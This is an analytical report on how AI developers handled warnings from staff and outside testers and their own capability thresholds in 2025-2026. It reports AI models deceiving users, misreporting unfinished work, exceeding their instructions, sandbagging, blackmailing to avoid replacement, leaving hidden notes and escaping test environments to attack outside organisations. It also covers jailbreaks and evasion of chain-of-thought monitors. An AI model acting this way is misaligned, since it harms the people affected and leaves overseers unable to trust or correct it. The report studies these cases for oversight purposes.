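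Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have accepted some of this advice. One employee wrote in a message that he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with under-age characters. But according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed and preferred to present the policy in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March, employees wrote that they had pushed hard for the parental control and that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

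In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. That August, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta said the passages were a mistake and removed them. It announced parental controls in October 2025, about a year and a half after its staff had asked for them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its companion chatbots while it built a new version.

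Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than former employees' memories, but New Mexico chose these ones to support its lawsuit, and most of what they show of Zuckerberg's views comes from other people's messages and notes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it selected showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots.

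Stone has a point, since Meta did partly heed its staff. It accepted limits on the most extreme uses, at least in principle, but rejected the parental control. The disagreement also differed from the one over GPT-4o. Meta's executives understood the safety staff's concerns without a better test, but they put more weight on adults' freedom and a less restricted product. A more precise warning would probably not have changed their minds.

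### The emails about monitoring at OpenAI

In late September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times report, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

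Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents is a basic part of running them.

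The employees' concern closely matched what went wrong, since OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Whether heeding the emails would have prevented the attack is less clear, because that depends on whether the employees meant this model or others, and on whether anyone would have understood the agents' notes in time. Still, a monitoring system has many chances to catch agents that work together unnoticed for months.

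The emails are among the better evidence in these cases, since the Times saw them. The claim that no new measures followed rests on the word of the employees, who spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly unfair, because the executives answered and gave the release schedule as their reason. If the employees' account is complete, the executives overrode the staff's objections.

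In August, before the emails became public, OpenAI said that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in its "highest risk workloads". It said it had since expanded the monitoring and set it up to escalate possible problems automatically. This explanation is compatible with the emails. If the company watched only the work it considered most dangerous, the monitoring could work only if it judged the danger correctly, and two employees had told executives that the newest models needed closer watching.

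The harm came before any decision to release the models, so OpenAI's usual pre-release review could not have prevented it. An employee who thinks the testing itself is dangerous has to persuade the people running the tests, who in this case were working towards a launch date. As with GPT-4o two years earlier, the product's schedule determined how carefully the company could check it.

The consequences for OpenAI went beyond its pause in training. It had already given up a finished model because of its staff's findings when California sued it in November, calling the company a "public nuisance".

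### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, after judging that it met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this the same day.

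The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra came out of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two of them (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back with the user.

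These faults are worse together than separately. When a model exceeds its instructions, the user can undo the damage if the model reports it honestly, but may not know about the damage if the model hides what it did. The risk is greater when the model's main selling point is that it can work unsupervised.

It is unclear who at OpenAI decided to cancel Astra 6.1. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the chief executive, a delegate or the board's safety committee could have made it. We also don't know whether Jain's team had to argue for it or everyone agreed once they saw the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government required it. Jackson credits the company for this but thinks it is reckless to rely on a private company to keep making such choices, particularly one that has repeatedly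 failed to contain its models.

The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it the day before DevDay, its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considers the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so OpenAI could not have counted on benefiting from it.

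On the other hand, OpenAI lost less by dropping this model than it would have by dropping most others. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. It also kept the base model (the model before the training that shapes its behaviour) for use in later releases. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* estimates that OpenAI could do most of the training for GPT-6.1 within a week. If that is right, the company lost some weeks of sales and suffered some embarrassment at DevDay, but lost little computing time.

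In both April 2025 and 2026, staff warned about a model's behaviour and OpenAI had commercial reasons to launch. But in 2026, the staff had scores showing that the new model was worse than the old one at two specific things. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had also listed deception among the problems that could block a launch, although it has not said that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under that rule. And after the attack on Hugging Face, an executive who released a model known to exceed its instructions would have had trouble explaining the decision if anything went wrong.

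### What changed before GPT-6.2

The cancellation applied to only one model in the 6.1 line. On October 26, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered another, GPT-6.1 Terra, with sections on whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. That same day, four weeks after the cancellation, SecureBio got access to a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, for outside testing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for users' hardest projects.

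The alignment results had improved, at least compared with the cancelled model. Drawing on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, it might fail to get three of a program's tests to pass and still tell the user that the program is finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this fault in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

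That looks uncomfortably close to one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which also gave misleading reports of its work. OpenAI may have found the new fault much milder. It says it applied its strongest safeguards yet and strengthened its internal security against models acting without authorisation. So the company seems to have fixed part of the problem in the model and relied on monitoring and other controls for some of the rest.

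In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so a score similar to the previous model's is less reassuring. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, and also considers GPT-6 Astra a poor standard, having found it quite badly misaligned.

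This is a weakness of judging each model against the last one. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so it could easily defend a successor that behaved about as well, whether or not GPT-6 Astra had been safe enough. In the terms used here, OpenAI heeded its staff's finding about GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less certain whether GPT-6.2 Astra addressed the concern behind that finding, and we can't say more without knowing what Jain's team advised about the new model.

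### The disputes over unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, a week after that launch, Axios reported that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic were in conflict with their executives over unreleased models. Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources described models far more capable than anything available to the public, and said these had been difficult, "if not impossible", to control during tests.

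Some of the employees want the companies to stop training such models altogether, while others think they can bring the models under control. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Many of the sources also said the executives were out of touch on safety and put profit first.

Two dozen sources at two companies are enough to establish that the conflict is real, but not how many employees share these fears, since worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist. The sources are also anonymous, and no published test lets outsiders check the judgment that the models may be impossible to control.

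The companies would deny being indifferent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues for developing the most advanced models more slowly. OpenAI has also called for pacing, and it can cite its training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra. But Amodei also wrote that authoritarian governments such as China's must agree to cooperate in slowing down. The employees who want training to stop are asking for something their own executives could order without anyone else's agreement.

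## What did companies do when outside testers and advisers objected?

Companies often acted on what outsiders told them but seldom checked afterward whether the outsiders were satisfied. Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4 after Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version, but it has no Apollo test results for the released version. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke through them, but AISI could not confirm that the repair worked.

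Outside testers and advisers rarely make clear objections. Most testers report what a model did and let the company decide what that means for the launch, but Apollo went further.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception that its own tests might miss. Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The public account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which quotes Apollo's summary at length.

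Apollo tested whether the snapshot would deceive its developers or users to reach a goal. The tests took place in invented settings, at companies with names like "SocialMedia Co.", and in most of them Apollo told the snapshot to pursue its goal "at any cost". It deceived more often than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up a lie under follow-up questions. If it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal, it could deliberately score badly. In a few cases it tried to write a self-spreading computer worm, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

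Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it did not consider the snapshot capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because the snapshot schemed so often.

Anthropic largely agreed with the finding. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the same snapshot, and it called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". It explained that early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set them up, and would even plan terrorist attacks on request, so they would also scheme if a tester's instructions invited them to. Anthropic then ran several more rounds of training, in which it restored a set of training data it had accidentally left out, and it believes this largely solved the problem.

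The obvious objection is that Apollo should have tested the final model too. Anthropic says it has no results from Apollo's tests on the version it released. It believes that this version behaves roughly like other released models in such situations, based partly on similar scenarios that it ran with its own automated tool. Those scenarios are evidence, but they are a poor substitute for Apollo's tests, because Anthropic had hired Apollo to catch what its own tests might miss. Anthropic also says that excessive obedience explained Apollo's results "largely but not entirely", and nobody outside the company knows whether the other causes remain in the released model. Anthropic does not explain why there was no second round of tests, so we can't tell whether it decided against one, ran out of time or never considered it.

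Anthropic's other tests give some reason for doubt. In one, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, so the figure does not predict how it would behave in an ordinary office. The released model also nearly always acted openly when it tried to preserve itself, whereas Apollo had worried about concealment. Still, the blackmail results would have been a good reason for Apollo to test the model again.

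Apollo advised against releasing an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic changed before launch. Some readers mistakenly took the release as Anthropic overriding that advice. Of the five possible outcomes, this case best fits the one where a change to the model made the finding out of date. Anthropic seems to have fixed much of what Apollo objected to, but without a retest we can't say that it followed the advice in full.

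It is harder to tell whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice against internal deployment. Anthropic mentions reviewing "actual internal and external pilot usage" of the snapshots it studied, so some people were using unfinished versions before the launch. Anthropic doesn't say whether the snapshot Apollo tested was among them. If it was, retraining the model later would not have addressed that advice.

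No rule at Anthropic required anyone to act on the advice. Under its safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, decided which level of safeguards the model needed based on its abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. Apollo's tests were part of a separate assessment of the model's alignment, which Anthropic was trying for the first time. That assessment had no threshold for deception, so a high rate was only something for executives to consider.

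Anthropic published Apollo's advice, including the sentence against deployment. It could have published the findings without that sentence, and few people would have known.

Apollo does not object to every model it tests, which makes its advice harder to dismiss. A year later it tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, this time on a version representative of the final model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo still found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than earlier models.

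### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not verify

OpenAI's bigger problem with GPT-5.5 was its safeguards against misuse for hacking. Testers at AISI, a government research body with no legal power to stop a release, found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had given them, including tasks that took the model many steps. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

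GPT-5.5's hacking ability made it worth breaking into. Digital Today reported that it succeeded 71.4% of the time on average on AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks. That was slightly more often than Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that only a small group of customers could use. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network without help in two of ten attempts.

OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI reported the jailbreak. But the version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI published the system card on April 23, 2026.

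OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers, and it says the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that they had found and verified. This covers only the jailbreaks from those campaigns. OpenAI reports AISI's work separately and does not claim that the safeguards blocked AISI's method.

Checking whether the old jailbreak still worked would probably have taken AISI less than the six hours it spent developing it. A thorough retest would have taken longer, because AISI would have needed time to adapt its attack to the repair, as a determined attacker would. Either way, OpenAI would have had to supply a correctly configured version and wait for the results, which might have taken only days.

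However, GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model if the repair turned out to be faulty. This works only if OpenAI notices the misuse in time, and a hacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

AISI published its own report on April 30, a week after the system card. By then GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and to outside developers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The report could still put pressure on OpenAI to improve the safeguards, but it came too late to affect the launch.

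OpenAI's account of AISI's work includes no recommendation to delay or cancel the release, so this was not an override either. OpenAI responded to the finding, but it is unclear whether the response was good enough. I would count the finding as partly heeded, which may be unfair to OpenAI if the final safeguards did stop the attack.

SecureBio got a better response later in the year, when it reported the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI sent it a repaired version that it could test properly.

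### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next big disagreement with OpenAI was over how to judge a model's behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cyberattacks.

AISI was interested in supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker corrupts software that other people build into their own products. Models had recently done this to real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Agents in one of AISI's own evaluations had caused similar trouble by acting maliciously on GitHub, which hosts such projects, and AISI had to help clean up.

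AISI built a simulation that gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, and Astra could not reach any real system. It could keep working on the exercise, give up, or attack someone outside it.

OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra carried out the unsanctioned attacks in 60 of 499 samples, or about 12%, when the instructions did not mention the internet. The figure fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but users often give unclear ones, and it is concerning that a model needs to be told not to attack strangers.

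Some of the attacks involved considerable planning. Astra submitted malicious code it had written to a simulated project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and first made honest contributions to win their trust. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what the exercise allowed in its written reasoning. It often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). The system card does not give the number of runs behind those percentages.

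The main reason for caution about this result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it knows nobody can get hurt. But AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing real damage. AISI was still running experiments to settle this when the system card came out.

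OpenAI's own tests produced more favourable results. In one, OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target next to a very hard hacking problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The system card's opening safety overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope, but does not mention AISI's supply-chain results. In the body of the card, OpenAI warns that a score of zero on its test is little evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

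Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI's forbidden target was part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's were other people's projects on what looked like the open internet, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of target without learning to avoid the other. OpenAI's general claim of better alignment may still hold across all its tests, but AISI reported in a September 28 post that Astra attempted such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

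AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra, since OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second line of defence. It asked the model to follow rules about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Astra followed them in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it has more control over what a monitor reads. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems without writing out any reasoning. AISI measured the length of problem that a model solves half the time, which had risen from 3.6 minutes to 30.9.

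AISI concluded from this that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not claim that the model would succeed, and it had not managed to finish the tests of the model acting over many steps that would have shown whether it would. It mentions the limited testing time as a weakness of its analysis.

Apollo had even less time with Astra, just three days. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But it showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

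OpenAI reports no recommendation on release from either organisation. SAG made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of Astra, but describes this as a copy of the system it already used internally and does not present it as a response to AISI.

Neither AISI nor Apollo had made a recommendation, so OpenAI had none to override. AISI had found a serious problem but was unsure how much it mattered, and Apollo had found little but was unsure whether that meant anything. Under an advisory system, a company can release a model while its testers are still unsure, and nobody has to record that it went against their advice. If OpenAI's rules had required outside testers to be satisfied first, the same uncertainty would have delayed the launch.

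The findings were public on the day of the release, deep in the system card. Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left them out. AISI published its post 25 days after the launch.

### The well-being council and adult mode

AISI and Apollo tested models for OpenAI. The company has also asked outsiders for advice on whole products, and those advisers have objected more bluntly.

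On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced a council of researchers in psychology, psychiatry and related fields to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI says that the members advise and ask questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Before OpenAI set up the council, some of its members had helped with parental controls, influencing which controls OpenAI built first and the tone of the messages it sends to parents when a teenager seems to be in distress.

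A few hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised OpenAI's staff. Staff called the feature adult mode or "Citron mode". OpenAI planned to release it that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January. The members objected unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

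In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode without setting a new date. It said it wanted to focus on other products and also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but said it still planned to release the feature. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the project was on hold with no clear path to release.

It would be easy to conclude that the council won. But OpenAI had several other reasons to stop:

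- Its age checks were failing. At times the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at roughly 100 million a week, so an error rate like that could have let in about 12 million of them.
- The models were hard to adapt. OpenAI had trained them to avoid erotic material, and engineers struggled to allow some of it while blocking scenes of abuse and other illegal content.
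- Staff objected too. They warned of compulsive use and of chatbots displacing real relationships, and one senior employee reportedly resigned over the plan.
- Investors were nervous, particularly after Grok, the chatbot of the rival company xAI, produced fake nude images of real people, including minors.
- OpenAI was cutting back on side projects. It announced the end of its video tool Sora in the same week as the report that adult mode was on hold.

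The last four reasons come mainly from *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*, a summary of the Financial Times report that does not mention the council. Both newspapers relied largely on people inside or close to the company, who would know more about the staff's objections than about the council's effect on executives.

The order of events also makes it less likely that the council caused the postponement. The launch had slipped once before the January meeting, and OpenAI still planned to go ahead at the time of that meeting. The Wall Street Journal seems to have reported the council's objection only after the March postponement, so public embarrassment over the unanimous vote can't explain the decision, though it may have made the plan harder to revive.

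There is some evidence that the council influenced the halt. OpenAI explained that it needed more research on the long-term effects of erotic conversations, including users' attachment to the chatbot, which was close to the council's first argument. Staff had raised similar worries, so the idea may have reached the executives from either group or both. My best guess is that the council made it a little easier for people inside OpenAI to argue for stopping, but that the age checks and the investors had more influence.

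In January, OpenAI was on course to override its advisers' unanimous advice. In March, it delayed the product, mostly because the age checks didn't work and investors weren't keen. Without those problems, the advice might well have made no difference.

The council had more obvious success with parental controls, when OpenAI had already decided to build them and was asking how. A company can accept that sort of advice without giving up much. It was much harder for OpenAI to let outsiders decide whether to launch a product that Altman had announced in public and expected to increase revenue.

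### The resignations at Axon

Outside the AI companies, advisers resigned at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. Axon had set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018 and was free to reject its advice. It sometimes followed that advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

In the spring of 2022, the board voted eight to four against letting a few police forces try drones armed with Tasers, Reuters reported. On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much more ambitious plan than the one the board had just rejected.

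The board criticised the plan publicly as soon as Axon announced it. On June 5, Smith said Axon was pausing the project. At almost the same time, nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They said they had pleaded with the company to hold back and that it had gone ahead anyway.

Smith reversed course in only three days. The resignations probably contributed, if he knew they were coming, but the announcement about armed drones in schools had also drawn wide criticism from people outside the board. Smith presented the pause as a chance to consult more people and did not concede that the board had been right.

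Axon overrode its board's eight-to-four vote when it announced the drones, then delayed the project after the reaction. The public quarrel and the walkout that followed may have led to the delay.

### What gave outside advice its weight

Early advice gave companies time to act. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to retrain it, and SecureBio reported its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before the launch. But early tests have a serious drawback because the company keeps changing the model afterward. Late tests cover a model closer to the finished product but leave little time to fix it. The solution is to test twice, once while there is still time to change the model and again when the changes are complete.

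The second test also affects who decides whether a problem is solved. Without it, the developer reports the fault, designs the fix and judges whether the fix worked. Anthropic and OpenAI may both have judged correctly, but the outside testers had found faults serious enough to need fixing, so their opinion of the fixes would have been useful. A retest would also restrict a company much less than a veto, because the company could still release a model that failed.

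Publicity mattered most while the decision was still open. Critics objected to Axon's drones when they were only a plan, so Smith could drop them without recalling anything. AISI published its fullest accounts of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra after people had begun to use the models. Axon's critics also had an easier story to tell. People can easily picture an armed drone in a classroom, but testers need several paragraphs to explain why fake contributions to a simulated software project are alarming, and they then have to admit that the model may have known it was a simulation.

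Most outside testers can't use resignation as leverage. Axon had recruited well-known experts partly for the credibility they lent it, so their departure hurt the company. If Apollo or AISI stopped testing a company's models in protest, the company would lose a useful check, but the testers would lose their access and the public would lose one of its few independent sources of information. Advisers can also resign only once, and the nine who left Axon's board had no seat on it when the company considered its next product.

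## Do companies keep to their capability thresholds when a model reaches them?

Companies usually add safeguards when they know or suspect that a model has reached a capability threshold, but they have been less willing to stop work. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused part of its work on the model and tightened security, then released Astra 27 days later. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, which it had never publicly used.

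Apollo, AISI and OpenAI's well-being council could only give companies their findings or opinions. A company that sets a threshold commits itself before it knows which launch the rule will delay, which should make the rule harder to set aside than an outsider's advice. But the company still judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

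A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's actions with the requirements of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

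| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | No pause, as OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet new security controls | Extra safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard |
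| August 18 | Kept its largest training run on hold and said it would revise the framework | Nothing further, though OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new controls | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient | The same |
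| September 3 | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of the release, and published reasons |

The two-week pause drew the most attention, but it was more a response to the Hugging Face attack than to the threshold. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. In August, the company attributed its slowdown to both the attack and the finding about Astra. According to Axios, it also told reporters that its new measures were more than a reaction to the attack. In its September 1 post, however, OpenAI said the pause came after the attack and was meant to harden the training systems.

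OpenAI was also slowing its research before it announced the finding. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

The large training run that OpenAI held back until August 28 was for future versions of Astra. Holding it back delayed those versions but probably had little effect on the model OpenAI released in September.

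Other steps followed directly from the finding. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its most capable models with tools. After August 7, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools inside the company. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused because they did not comply. These measures took up computing power and researchers' time, and the company might not have taken them so soon without a threshold.

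OpenAI could also have argued for a lower rating. Its experts had Astra attack a browser without guidance. Astra broke into a version that lacked some security features after 29 hours, and into the official release after 12 more. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. These results are alarming, but the threshold requires exploits in "many" such systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

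OpenAI could have used Irregular's last point to justify a lower rating, but it rated the model Critical anyway. That decision brought stricter duties and closer scrutiny, though it also had a benefit for OpenAI, since a frightening rating is publicity for a powerful model.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. By August 18, it was allowing some training and tests under the new security rules while the rest was on hold.

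OpenAI can argue that this satisfied the framework, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified a standard, which it could do on paper before building anything. It can also argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating. The second argument is weaker, because the framework requires extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. OpenAI also says in its May 2026 governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

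The first argument depends on dates that OpenAI has not published. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had defined its stronger security requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If it had finished before August 7, it had a standard ready and could continue the work that met it. If it was still defining the requirements after August 7 while any Astra training continued, then on a strict reading it broke the rule.

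A complete halt would have delayed the safety and alignment research that was supposed to make Astra safe, because that research needed access to the model. OpenAI moved this research to the secure systems first. A better rule might have let safety research continue and stopped everything else, but OpenAI did not write its rule that way.

### The update that did not arrive

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. On August 18, it still described the revision as future work. When it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. It published a general account of its safeguards on November 18 but does not appear to have issued a new version of the framework by early December.

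OpenAI said it expected to update the framework, but it didn't promise to, and it never said it would hold back a model until the update was ready. The update was meant to fill a gap in the 2025 framework, which spends several pages on safeguards and security for High models but has no equivalent for Critical ones. The governance framework doesn't fill that gap. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but it describes the safeguards only in general terms.

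When OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, there was no published Critical standard to check them against, so outsiders who thought the controls too weak could not point to a requirement that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI did describe many of its controls, which is useful, but it confirmed the rating and cleared the model for release in the same post.

Critics had noticed a similar problem in the rules for less dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that even at the High level it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

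OpenAI had a reason to wait before publishing a Critical standard. The Hugging Face attack had just shown that its training systems were less secure than it thought, and rules written in the spring would probably have missed some of those lessons. But OpenAI defined new security requirements for its own engineers within weeks, so it could have published a provisional standard before it released the model, leaving out details that would help attackers.

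### What the restrictions on Astra achieved

OpenAI limited what most customers could do with Astra. In its tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working exploit demonstration with the standard safeguards, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders. Fortune (2026) reported before the launch that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue afterwards.

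The standard version also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for new jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. All this is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had made it much harder for an ordinary customer to use Astra's Critical abilities.

The evidence is weaker on what Astra might do by itself. If a dangerous model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires the company's case for those safeguards to hold up anyway. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught this only 2.1% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities this way, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

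OpenAI responds that Astra rarely misbehaves unless someone tells it to. In another test, a monitor that could see all of Astra's actions caught every successful attack on a forbidden target. The case for release therefore relied heavily on Astra's good behaviour, but the UK's AISI had found that Astra attacked outsiders in about 12% of runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet. The safeguards may still have been sufficient, as OpenAI claimed, but OpenAI's own rule made this the hardest part of the case to prove.

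A model that deliberately does badly on a test could cross a capability threshold without triggering the safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so Astra evidently did not hide its hacking skills, but a later model might.

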